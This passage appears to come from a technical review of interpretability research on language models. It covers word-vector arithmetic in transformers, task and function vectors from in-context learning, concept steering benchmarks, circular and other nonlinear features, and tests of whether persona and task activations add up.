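In word analogies, researchers add word vectors and look up the word nearest to the sum. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found that a transformer sometimes performs the addition itself. They used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activity after each layer to get the word the model would produce if it stopped there. When GPT2-Medium had to name the capital of Poland, the top word was "Poland" at layer 18 and "Warsaw" after layer 19. The change came from layer 19's feedforward part, which processes each token separately and adds its result to the token's activation vector.

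Merullo and colleagues saved the vector that this part had added for Poland. They then gave the model a meaningless repeating pattern, "table mug free China", which it would normally continue with "China". When they replaced the feedforward outputs of layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector, the model produced "Beijing", even though the prompt hadn't mentioned capitals.

Across many countries, the effect was modest. The correct capital rose from about 10th place to 3rd on average, and came first in 21.3% of cases. A vector for capitalizing words put the right answer first in 53.5% of cases, and one for the past tense in only 7.8%. In about 37% of the tests with countries, the vector had no real effect. Some of the remaining errors were other cities, such as Vienna for Armenia. These errors suggest that the vector may partly work by favoring city names in general, with the stored country determining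 which city ranks highest, much as plain similarity to C was enough to answer many of the word analogies.

Merullo and colleagues found the mechanism only for one-to-one relations, such as that between a country and its capital, and not when several answers are possible or several inputs share an answer. It also played no visible role when the answer was already in the prompt. In that case, removing some feedforward parts did little harm, presumably because attention can copy the answer.

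Adding a fixed vector is a special case of a linear map, which can also rotate and stretch the subject's activation vector before the addition. Lee and colleagues describe later work in which Merullo's group found that linear maps tend to work for relations whose words often occur together in the training text, such as country and capital, and to fail for rarer ones, such as company and CEO. This fits the co-occurrence explanation of word vectors, but the correlation doesn't establish that frequency is the cause.

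### Two relations in a row

If one vector can lead from a country to its capital, a model might answer a question that involves two relations in two steps. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, tested this with 18 tasks. One task asks for the Spanish translation of a word's antonym ("bogus" to "authentic" to "auténtico"), and another asks for the birth year of a film's director. The prompts contained ten examples but no description of the task.

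A model that can do two steps separately may still fail to combine them. Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters failed the combination on 20% to 100% of the questions for which it could do each step, depending on the task. On a selection of four tasks, the failure rate was still 39% for the version with 405 billion parameters and 18% for o4-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers.

Khandelwal and Pavlick then used the logit lens on questions that the 3-billion-parameter model answered correctly. In the antonym task, the English antonym appeared in the middle layers, before its translation, while in the film task, the birth year appeared without any sign of the director. In 82% of examples, the intermediate result was either strongly present or almost absent.

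They could partly predict whether an intermediate result would appear. For each task, they fitted one vector that, when added to the input's vector at the bottom of the model, should give the answer's output vector at the top. The better this offset fitted new examples, the less often an intermediate result appeared (r² = 0.65 across the 12 tasks with enough data). Four other models gave similar values. General linear maps predicted the pattern less well (average r² = 0.53). One interpretation is that the model represents "film to director's birth year" as a single relation with its own offset, and computes intermediate results only for combinations that lack one.

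That interpretation needs some caution because birth years probably have similar output vectors, so one offset could come close to all of them without depending on the film. Comparing the result with shuffled answers would show how much this matters. With another decoding method, the correlation fell to 0.30. The logit lens can also miss intermediate results that the model stores in a different form.

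An intervention supports the two-step account for antonyms. Khandelwal and Pavlick took an activation vector from a prompt for the German translation of one word's antonym and inserted it into a prompt for the Spanish translation of a different word's antonym. This made the Spanish translation of the first word's antonym more likely. The vector must therefore have carried the antonym itself, and later layers must have translated it.

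### Detecting a concept and steering with it

The offset between two mean activations is now a standard tool for both reading and steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this method, under the name DiffMean, with others on 500 concepts in two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each concept had 144 training texts, half of which expressed it, and DiffMean is the offset between the mean activations of the two halves.

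The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. For steering, a language model rated each output from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. The table gives averages over both models, with ranks in parentheses.

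| Method | What it uses | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | Offset between the two means | 0.942 (1) | 0.239 (6) |
| Linear probe | Weights of a trained classifier | 0.940 (2) | 0.098 (11) |
| ReFT-r1 | One vector trained for both jobs | 0.938 (3) | 0.543 (5) |
| Prompting | Instructions in words | 0.929 (4) | 0.894 (1) |
| SAE-A | Autoencoder direction that best sorts the training texts | 0.917 (5) | 0.157 (8) |
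| Word counts | Classifier on the text alone | 0.914 (6) | – |
| Supervised steering vector | Vector trained to make the concept texts likelier | 0.912 (7) | 0.026 (12) |
| LAT | Main direction of differences between random pairs | 0.712 (8) | 0.127 (9) |
| SAE | Autoencoder direction with a matching label | 0.695 (9) | 0.165 (7) |
| PCA | First principal component of the concept texts | 0.652 (10) | 0.105 (10) |
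| Integrated gradients | Sensitivity of a classifier to its input | 0.426 (11) | – |
| Input × gradient | Sensitivity of a classifier to its input | 0.246 (12) | – |
| LoReFT | Small trained change to the activity | – | 0.741 (2) |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | Change to all weights | – | 0.676 (3) |
| LoRA | Small trained change to the weights | – | 0.615 (4) |

(A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate network that learns a large set of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them.)

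The top three detection scores don't differ significantly, but the steering scores differ a great deal, and the linear probe falls from 2nd place in detection to 11th in steering. This is not very surprising, given the distinction between offsets and classifier weights. A probe's weights are used to read the activity, and adding them to it makes sense only if the ordinary dot product is the right inner product. Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their results show that a direction can be good for detecting a concept and still steer poorly.

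High detection scores are also weak evidence about the geometry, because counting words scored 0.914 without using the model's activations. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts with the concept, while the Gemma model under study wrote most of those without it, so DiffMean probably includes some difference in style between the two models. The evaluation did include harder texts by GPT-4o-mini that used a related word in another sense.

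DiffMean steered better than the autoencoders but far worse than asking for the concept in the prompt. With every method, the model followed instructions less well as steering strength increased. The offset therefore affects the output but also disturbs other things, which the third form of the hypothesis rules out.

### Features without a single direction

Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which all the features a network uses have linear directions, from a weak form, in which some do. A counterexample refutes only the strong form, so they propose stating each claim for a particular model, layer, feature and data set, and specifying whether the model uses the feature or only contains it.

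Describing a feature the wrong way can make it look like an exception to linear representation. Lee and colleagues cite a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear classifiers could tell black pieces from white ones with only 62% to 75% accuracy, but could tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. The current player alternates between black and white, so a piece's color depends on the combination of its owner (current player or opponent) and whose turn it is, and no sum of an owner vector and a turn vector can represent it.

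Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found an exception that is harder to remove by redescribing it. They trained gated recurrent networks to memorize and repeat a sequence of tokens. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 units, distinguished positions in the sequence by magnitude instead of direction. The tokens formed layers of different sizes, which the researchers compare to an onion.

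Storing the digits 3, 7 and 2 as the single number 0.372 works in a similar way. No threshold separates the numbers with a 7 in second place from the rest, since 0.30 lies between 0.27 and 0.37. Reading the second digit requires identifying the first and subtracting its contribution. Yet the offsets are parallel, because changing the second digit from 5 to 7 adds 0.02 whatever the first digit is. In this idealized version, the offset form of the hypothesis holds but the classifier form fails.

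The onion representation therefore refutes the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, but the result is narrow. Networks with 128 or more units stored each position in its own linear subspace, and the task was much simpler than language modeling.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found language model features that are exceptions to one-dimensional linearity. They grouped similar autoencoder directions and looked for groups whose activity no rotation could split into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months each formed a circle in calendar order. A circle can't be split into independent coordinates, because when one is at its maximum, the other must be zero.

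Models also use these circles. Engels and colleagues asked Mistral and Llama 3 8B questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly, and Llama answered 29 correctly. They then edited the activation vector for the named day, moving its position on the circle to another day's point and replacing the rest of the vector with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about the other day.

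This refutes the claim that every feature is a single direction. Engels and colleagues agree with the usual reply that a circle still lies in a two-dimensional linear subspace and is linear in that sense. Yao and colleagues also consider circles compatible with linearity, provided that the claim specifies a subspace and not a line. The number of dimensions matters because any seven points lie in a subspace of at most six dimensions. Accepting this reply also means giving up the common offset, because no fixed vector means "one day later" on the circle, as with the circle of months in word vectors.

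The circle of days may also not be continuous. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" moved the activity toward Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the test in Llama 3.1 with explicit clock times. The shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size. Moving the activity halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time for an event by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along a separate early-to-late direction changed the prediction by one to two hours. So time of day has an ordinary steering direction, which lies almost entirely outside the plane of the circle.

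When Gupta and colleagues moved the activity around the ring at an early layer, the output changed little near each day's position and abruptly between positions. They conclude that the days are seven separate states in a circular arrangement. The output changed more smoothly when they intervened near the last layer, which may explain why earlier work had found a continuous ring. They also cite 2026 work by Feucht and colleagues, which reports that a model can have a circular arrangement without using it for the calculation.

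Gupta and colleagues' most direct evidence on additivity comes from ordinary web text. They took thousands of excerpts ending in a day of the week and replaced that day with each of the other six. Within the plane of the ring, activity for the same day typically varied between excerpts by 0.65 times the ring's radius. Subtracting each excerpt's average over the seven days reduced this spread to 0.23. The remaining spread comes from the interaction between day and context, and its variance in this plane is only about 5% of the variance between days (0.23² compared with 1). The offset from Monday to Tuesday is therefore nearly the same in different sentences, but it differs from the offset between Thursday and Friday.

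## Task and function vectors in language models

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. Given "apple → red, lime → green, corn →", a model will usually answer "yellow", even though the prompt doesn't name the task and the model's weights stay the same. In 2023, two research groups found that a single vector can hold much of what a model gets from the examples. Inserting this vector into the model's activations while it processes a prompt without examples often makes it perform the task. Researchers can therefore directly test whether sums of task vectors work as instructions by adding and subtracting the vectors and observing what the model does.

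### Copying one activation vector

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts with an arrow between each input and its output. Their method has three steps:

1. Give the model several examples followed by an irrelevant query, such as "plum →", and save the activation vector at the last arrow after layer L.
2. Give the model a new prompt that contains only the real query, "corn →".
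3. Replace the activation vector at this arrow after layer L with the saved one, and let the remaining layers compute the answer.

The irrelevant query keeps the answer for "corn" out of the saved vector, and the later layers can't use the examples because the second prompt has none. Hendel and colleagues chose L by trying different layers on separate data, and layers in the middle of the model worked best.

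They call the saved vector a task vector, but it comes from one prompt and is not an average of several. Vectors from 50 different prompts for the same task formed a cluster separate from those of other tasks, so the vector depends much less on the choice of examples than on the task.

The tests covered 18 tasks with one-token answers, such as naming the next letter, translating a word or naming a country's capital. The seven models (three sizes of LLaMA, three of Pythia, and GPT-J) had 2.8 to 30 billion parameters and are far weaker than current ones. With the vector, the models kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with examples. Without the vector or examples, they reached only 10% to 20%.

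These averages hide large differences between tasks, which are listed in the appendix of *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. In GPT-J, replacing the examples with the vector lowered accuracy on English-to-French translation from 54% to 34% but raised it on the next-letter task from 86% to 100%. LLaMA with 30 billion parameters named the first item of a list 96% of the time without any examples, so the vector could improve accuracy on that task by at most 4 percentage points.

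Hendel and colleagues also tested the model when the vector and the examples in the prompt indicated different tasks. When the examples showed the past tense and the vector came from a prompt about the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other pairings, it performed the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. So even when examples are available, the later layers rely mostly on the vector.

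### Summing the outputs of selected heads

Each attention layer contains several heads, each of which retrieves information from earlier tokens and adds its output to the current token's activation vector. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the heads that carry information about the task.

They began with a simpler method, averaging the last token's activation vector over many antonym prompts and adding this mean to prompts without examples. At layer 12 of GPT-J, this produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. The mean therefore contains the task, but it also contains everything else that the prompts have in common at that token. Their main method tries to isolate the useful part:

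1. For each task, average the output of every head at the last token over 100 prompts with ten examples each.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that a prompt no longer demonstrates a task. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
3. Average this rise over tasks and prompts, and keep the heads with the largest values. In GPT-J, these were 10 of 448 heads.
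4. For each task, add up the average outputs of the selected heads. The sum is the task's function vector.
5. Add the function vector to the last token's activation vector about a third of the way through the layers, in a prompt without examples.

Step 2 is an intervention, so the method selects heads by their effect on the answer rather than by how clearly their activity separates the tasks.

The table gives average accuracy on six tasks: antonyms, capitalization, capitals, French translation, past tenses and plurals. It includes only queries that the model answered correctly with ten ordinary examples, so 100% would mean the vector fully replaced those examples.

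| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

In GPT-J, adding the mean activation at the same depth gave only 9.5% accuracy without examples, so selecting heads made a large difference. On 34 more tasks, the function vectors reached 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2.

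The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally continues "The word 'daily' means" with "every day". With the French translation vector, it wrote "tous les jours" instead.

A single function vector can turn words into their antonyms in both directions, which a fixed offset between word vectors can't do. Suppose adding an offset v to the vector for "big" gave the vector for "small". Adding v again would have to give "big", so 2v = 0 and the two words would have the same vector. A function vector changes what the later layers do with the word instead of turning "big" into "small" by itself, much as a constant rule input changes the dynamics of a recurrent network. Consistent with this, function vectors had almost no effect when Todd and colleagues added them in the last layers, where too little computation remains. By contrast, the vectors that Merullo and colleagues took from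 feedforward layers worked best near the end of the network.

Part of the effect may still come from favoring the right kind of answer. Passing the capitals vector through GPT-J's output step gives "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris" among the top words. Todd and colleagues tested this explanation by building replacement vectors that favored each word in the vocabulary almost exactly as much as the originals did. Accuracy on capitals fell from 83.2% to 29.0%, so favoring capital cities is not enough to produce the full effect. Accuracy on French translation fell only from 44.7% to 42.0%. The French result is weak evidence about the role of vocabulary, because matching 50,000 word probabilities nearly determines the vector's direction.

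### A parallelogram of functions on lists

Todd and colleagues then tested whether function vectors add up. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", a model can copy the first item (Italy), name the first item's capital (Rome), copy the last item (France) or name the last item's capital (Paris). If the four function vectors form a parallelogram, then

last item's capital = last item + first item's capital − first item

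The researchers added the right-hand side to GPT-J's activity while it processed a list given without any examples. The coefficients add up to 1, so any component shared by all function vectors is added once, as it would be with the real function vector for naming the last item's capital.

They repeated the test with seven other operations in place of "capital", and with two sizes of Llama 2. Each cell in the table gives three accuracies in percent: with ten examples, with the function vector measured for the combined task, and with the sum of the other three vectors. Unlike the previous table, this one includes queries that the model answers incorrectly when given examples.

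| Operation on the last item | GPT-J | Llama 2, 13 billion | Llama 2, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 25 / 2 / 7 | 53 / 26 / 17 | 67 / 43 / 47 |
| Capitalize | 91 / 64 / 76 | 94 / 63 / 70 | 99 / 93 / 95 |
| Country to capital | 32 / 15 / 60 | 86 / 73 / 37 | 81 / 91 / 94 |
| English to French | 45 / 16 / 6 | 75 / 32 / 12 | 84 / 13 / 17 |
| Present to past | 89 / 18 / 29 | 96 / 22 / 24 | 98 / 93 / 94 |
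| Singular to plural | 90 / 28 / 29 | 89 / 43 / 53 | 98 / 69 / 69 |
| Capitalize first letter | 75 / 76 / 95 | 85 / 89 / 89 | 67 / 60 / 68 |
| Product to company | 35 / 30 / 41 | 47 / 44 / 60 | 49 / 34 / 34 |
| Average | 60 / 31 / 43 | 78 / 49 / 45 | 80 / 62 / 65 |

In 20 of the 24 cases, the sum did at least as well as the vector measured for the combined task. In seven cases it did better than the ten examples, most clearly for capitals in GPT-J (60% compared with 32%). Perhaps GPT-J often fails to infer the combined task from the examples, while the sum is built from the vectors for three simpler tasks, which are easier to infer.

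The sum reached less than half the accuracy of the examples in nine cases, but in most of these the measured vector did badly too. For French translation in the largest model, for example, the examples scored 84%, the measured vector 13% and the sum 17%. Such cases are failures of function vectors in general and provide little evidence about addition. The clearest failure of addition is capitals in the middle-sized model, where the measured vector scored 73% and the sum 37%. The same sum worked very well in the largest model, so "last" and "capital" can be combined by addition.

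Every row adds the same offset, last item − first item, to a different vector. With copying included, nine operations on two positions give 18 function vectors. An additive description can be built from ten of them, which leaves the other eight as independent tests, and Todd and colleagues report on all eight. This is a broader test than the few parallelograms in the COG and 20-task networks.

The tables show accuracy, not angles or distances, so they don't reveal how large the interaction is. They also don't show the effect of adding only the vector for the first item's capital, without the offset. That might be enough if a model tended to use the last item anyway. This is less of a worry for LLaMA. In Hendel and colleagues' tests without examples, its 13-billion-parameter version named the first letter of a list 77% of the time and the last letter 7% of the time. GPT-J had no such strong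 preference (30% and 24%).

This sum consists of measured internal activity and enters at only one token in one layer, unlike the combined rule input Anti + (Delayed Go − Go). An instruction in words, such as "name the capital of the last country", would instead pass through all the layers and remain available to attention. The sum's success therefore shows that the later layers respond to the combined vector itself. The language models were also not given a separate code for each combination during training.

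Todd and colleagues suggest that addition works here because choosing a word and transforming it rely on different mechanisms. All eight operations combine one choice with one transformation, so the results don't show whether two transformations, such as finding a capital and translating it, would add up as well. (*Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) describes additive analogies between weights that a network adapts rapidly to each task.)

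### A vector as one blended example

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a task vector acts like a single example, made by blending all the examples in the prompt. They derive this from a simplified transformer with linear attention. Given examples with inputs xᵢ and outputs yᵢ, one layer of this network answers a query x with a vector proportional to

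Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x)

Each example's output thus counts in proportion to how similar its input is to the query. A task vector replaces the examples with one blended input X = Σ βᵢxᵢ and one blended output Y = Σ βᵢyᵢ, where the βᵢ are weights. The answer becomes

Y (X·x)

The query now determines only the number that multiplies Y. Mathematicians call this a rank-one map, because all its outputs lie on one line.

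Such a map generally can't swap two vectors. Suppose x and y are nonzero, and the map turns x into y and y back into x. Both are then multiples of Y, so y = cx for some number c. The map turns x into cx, so it turns cx into c²x. This must equal x, so c is 1 or −1, and y is x or −x.

For example, suppose "a" is (1, 0), "A" is (0, 1), and the two examples are "a → A" and "A → a". If the examples stay separate, the query "a" has a dot product of 1 with the first input and 0 with the second, so the answer is "A". If they are blended equally, X = Y = (½, ½), and the answer to "a" is (¼, ¼), which is equally close to both letters.

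Dong and colleagues tested this prediction in Llama-7B by mixing examples of a task with examples of its reverse, so the model had to infer from each query whether to apply the task or its reverse. The table gives accuracy in percent with ten examples and with Hendel's kind of vector.

| Pair | First to second | Second to first | Both directions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase, uppercase | 100 / 91 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 55 |
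| English, French | 83 / 84 | 82 / 70 | 54 / 35 |
| English, Italian | 84 / 78 | 82 / 74 | 70 / 47 |
| English, Spanish | 92 / 88 | 89 / 75 | 64 / 43 |
| "go", "going" | 99 / 95 | 100 / 97 | 80 / 41 |
| "go", "went" | 98 / 91 | 99 / 96 | 52 / 33 |
| "go", "gone" | 82 / 82 | 94 / 65 | 55 / 33 |
| "dog", "dogs" | 88 / 78 | 94 / 89 | 76 / 51 |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 100 / 98 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 83 / 73 |

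Letter case is the clearest result. With the vector, the model usually found the right letter but chose its case almost at random. In several other rows, mixing the directions also made the model much less accurate when it was given examples. For "go" and "went", its accuracy with examples fell from 98% or more to 52%, so much of the difficulty there does not come from the vector.

Copying corresponds to y = x in the proof, and Dong and colleagues match antonyms to y = −x. But the vectors for "happy" and "sad" are probably not literally opposite, since the words occur in similar sentences. A simpler explanation is that "give the opposite" is the same instruction for both words, whereas changing the case requires the model to check the word's current case and then choose between two operations.

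The proof is too strict to describe Llama's word vectors literally. A rank-one map sends every query to a multiple of the same Y, so it couldn't turn "a" into "A" and "b" into "B" either, but the vector scored 91% on that. Some other part of the model must supply the individual letters. The proof also treats the map's output as the complete answer, whereas transformer layers add their output to the vector they receive, giving x + Y(X·x). This can swap x and y if Y = y − x, X·x = 1 and X·y = −1. If all pairs of letters had the same offset, one such map could in principle swap all of them. A rank-one limit is therefore only one possible explanation for the failure on letter case.

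*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that the vector is a blend. The study measured each example's contribution by blocking attention from the last token to all the other examples, then fitted one weight for each position in the prompt, shared across a batch of prompts. In Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, the weighted sum had an average cosine of at least 0.925 with the real function vector, and inserting it preserved most of the effect. The high cosine is partly expected because vectors for the same task resemble each other anyway, but the result also passed a test against a null hypothesis. The additivity is across several examples of one task, not across the parts of a combined task.

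The blend weights examples unequally. Some examples fit more than one task. For instance, a letter that the rule leaves unchanged could equally illustrate copying. In prompts with many ambiguous examples, the selected heads attended more to the unambiguous ones. This preference became stronger when examples could draw on information from earlier ones, so an example's contribution depends on the others.

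A vector that blends several examples can also work better than one real example. In Dong and colleagues' tests with Llama-13B, a vector from ten examples scored 85% on a group of grammar tasks, compared with 56% for a prompt with one real example. They tried to overcome the limit on mixed directions by inserting a different vector at every arrow of a prompt that also contained examples. With four examples, this method scored 72.5% on these tasks, compared with 70.4% for a single vector and 67.2% for the examples alone. Using several vectors therefore helped, as predicted, but only slightly.

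### Instructions and examples

A prompt can also describe a task in words. If the model represented the task independently of how the prompt specifies it, the instruction "name the capital" and ten country-capital pairs should produce much the same vector.

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extended Todd's method to written instructions for about 50 tasks. They replaced the shuffled examples with text that gave no information about the task, such as Wikipedia passages or instructions for other tasks. In the best models, the resulting function vectors raised accuracy on prompts without examples from below 20% to above 50%.

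But they came mostly from different heads. The 20 most influential heads for instructions and the 20 for examples had only seven in common in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. This is still far more than expected by chance, since two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 on average.

Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one. Part of the gain comes from making a larger change to the activations, since adding the same vector twice helped about as much in some models. The difference between the sets of heads is better evidence that the two vectors contain different information. Heads selected with instructions produced fairly good vectors from prompts with examples, while heads selected with examples did worse on prompts with instructions. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the two mechanisms partly overlap, but note that their method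 can't rule out a common representation elsewhere in the model.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) looked for such a representation by ranking heads in two ways: by Todd's measure of how much a head affects the answer, and by how consistent a head's activity for the same concept was across prompt formats, such as open questions and multiple choice. The top heads in both rankings were in similar layers, but the two top-20 lists had almost no heads in common. A researcher who selects heads for the most consistent geometry may therefore choose ones that do little to produce the answer.

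### Where a usable vector forms

Similarly, researchers can often identify a task from a token's activations even when copying those activations into another prompt has little effect. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, gave Gemma 3 models prompts that marked questions with "Q:" and answers with "A:". From the first complete example onward, a linear classifier could distinguish 14 tasks almost perfectly using activations from any of these format tokens, although the tokens were the same in every task. But when they copied activation vectors into prompts without examples, as Hendel had done, only vectors from the colon just before an answer reliably led the model to perform the task. Vectors from the other tokens had almost no effect on most tasks.

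For 12 of the 14 tasks, the vector at that colon improved as the prompt included more examples. The other two tasks required counting the colors or fruits in a list of three words. The models counted better with 32 examples, but the vector recovered less than half of this accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, which one vector at one token may not allow.

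A single vector also does not cover a sequence of different tasks. When the model had to apply one operation to the first word and another to the second, the vector before the answer supported only the first operation. Usable information about the second operation appeared later, at the comma before the second answer. The vector for "antonym" also differed slightly depending on whether the task stood alone or began a longer sequence, whereas an exactly reusable part would stay the same. Some of this difference may come from the other words in the prompt.

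Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, found the same division in a more practical task. They gave Llama-3-8B a description of a car and had it write the car's color, city and model in a fixed format. The usual vector, inserted just before the answer, left the average probability of the correct color at 2%, the same as without any vector. Using a separate vector for each field, taken from the corresponding place in the last example, raised it to 61%. The car in the example usually had another color, so the vector must have encoded something like "fill in the color" rather than "red". Like the recurrent networks that assemble Delayed Anti from motifs, the model handles the parts one after another, and a single vector at the start doesn't contain them all.

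Choosing the token is harder with images, because they have no last token that gathers all the information about the task. *Finding Visual Task Vectors* (Hojel, Bai and colleagues, 2024) studied a model that is given an example image, its altered version and a new image, and fills in the altered version of the new one. The researchers averaged the output of every attention head for four tasks: separating an object from its background, brightening a dark image, filling in a missing region and adding color. They then used an automatic search to choose which outputs to replace with these averages. The model performed the tasks better this way than with an example image. The comparison somewhat favors the vectors, because the search used ten images per task and their correct results. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) applies Todd's procedure to relations between objects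 in images.

Most of these experiments use tasks that take only a few words to state. Negation is harder because its effect depends on the structure of the sentence. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) compared finding the negation word in a sentence with finding its scope, the part of the sentence it affects. In "I do not call customer service often", the negation word is "not" and the scope is "call customer service often".

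Yanaka and Yamamoto tested GPT-J and Qwen3-4B on sentences that the models had answered correctly with ten examples. When Todd's function vector or Hendel's task vector replaced the examples, accuracy at identifying the negation word was about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B, but accuracy at identifying its scope was between 0% and 50%. The models also did poorly when they only had to name the last word of the scope, so longer answers, which may be harder to produce from one vector, can't be the whole reason for the gap. Replacing the activation vector worked better for scope than adding a function vector. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that replacement can overwrite what earlier layers have computed, while addition leaves it in place.

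## Personas, symbolic operations and grid changes: tests of additivity in 2026

Adding function vectors can make a language model perform a combined task, but we can't tell from the model's accuracy how strongly the parts interact, or whether a vector measured in one situation is right for another. Three studies from 2026 measured the changes in activations more directly. They combined personas with tasks, carried an operation over from numbers to letters, and moved and recolored cells in a grid.

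### A persona and a task

Xu studied prompts such as "As Warren Buffett, recommend a book". The persona and the task each have a neutral version, "a thoughtful person" and giving advice on a difficult decision, so each combination requires four prompts. If h is the activation vector at one layer and token, the three differences are

Δ(persona) = h(Buffett, advice) − h(thoughtful person, advice)

Δ(task) = h(thoughtful person, book) − h(thoughtful person, advice)

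Δ(both) = h(Buffett, book) − h(thoughtful person, advice)

The interaction is Δ(both) − Δ(persona) − Δ(task). Each h comes from a single prompt, not an average over many, so the differences also include effects of the prompts' particular wording.

A short grid combined 3 tasks with 4 famous personas. A longer one combined 6 tasks with 8 personas, each described in detail, such as a software engineer who worries about single points of failure. The main model was Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters.

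To test the sum, Xu gave the model the full prompt, replaced the activation vector at one layer and token with h(thoughtful person, advice) + Δ(persona) + Δ(task), and let the remaining layers run as usual. Xu used KL divergence to measure how much this changed the model's probabilities over the next ten tokens. A value of 0 means no change, and Xu treats values below 0.1 as practically no change. The table gives medians for Gemma.

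| Grid and token | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 14 | Layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, last token of the prompt | 0.0004 | 0.033 | 0.371 | 1.371 |
| Short, first token of the answer | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.049 | – |
| Short, second token of the answer | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.060 | – |
| Long, last token of the prompt | – | 0.072 | 0.229 | 0.518 |
| Long, first token of the answer | – | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.157 |
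| Long, second token of the answer | – | 0.012 | 0.056 | 0.138 |

The sum works well in early and middle layers and less well in later layers, especially at the last token of the prompt. The pattern was similar in two small Qwen models. In the smaller one, the medians at layer 7 were between 0.014 and 0.030 on both grids.

The interaction is not small, though. At layer 14 on the short grid, the median cosine between Δ(both) and the sum was 0.935 at the first token of the answer. In at least half of the combinations, the interaction was therefore at least 35% as long as Δ(both), whatever the length of the sum. Yet the median KL divergence there was only 0.049.

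Xu suggests that normalization could explain this. Each layer rescales the activation vector before using it, which would hide some errors in length. But rescaling can only remove the part of the error that points along the activation vector. It is also possible that most directions have little effect on the output. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, calculated which small changes to an activation vector affect the predictions of four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, or about 1% of the dimensions. A long interaction vector would do little harm if it lay mostly outside those directions.

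### What the later layers can still read

The low KL values may also arise because the persona and the task are still in the prompt, where later layers can retrieve them through attention. A substitution at layer 6 leaves many layers to correct any error, while one at layer 18 leaves few. This could produce much of the pattern in the table even if the sum were a poor prediction. Substituting the vector from the neutral prompt, or from the prompt with only the task, would test this, but Xu reports no such comparison. If those substitutions also gave a KL divergence near zero, the low values would be little evidence of additivity.

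In a test of longer outputs, Xu had Gemma write 80 tokens for each of 24 combinations of a detailed persona and a review task, then checked for words typical of the persona, such as "scalability" for the engineer or "symptoms" for the doctor.

| Condition | Outputs with at least one typical word |
|---|---|
| Full prompt, no change | 16 of 24 |
| Full prompt, additive prediction at layer 14 | 14 of 24 |
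| Full prompt, Δ(persona) subtracted at layer 14 | 15 of 24 |
| Prompt without the persona | 1 of 24 |

Subtracting the persona's vector did no more harm than inserting the additive prediction. Xu attributes this to attention, which can still bring in the persona from the prompt. But attention can also do this in the additive condition, so the 14 successes show that inserting the sum did not disrupt the output, but not that the sum supplied the persona.

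Xu also removed the persona from the prompt, so that the inserted vector had to supply it. Without an intervention, the median KL divergence from the real persona's output was 3.05. Inserting the additive prediction at the last token of the prompt reduced it to 2.84, and inserting the true activation vector from the full prompt reduced it to 2.64. Inserting the additive prediction at three to nine layers gave values between 2.81 and 3.04. Even the true vector removed only 13% of the divergence, so the interaction is not the main obstacle here. A function vector can often replace examples when the answer is one word, but a persona affects every sentence, and the model apparently keeps using the text that describes it.

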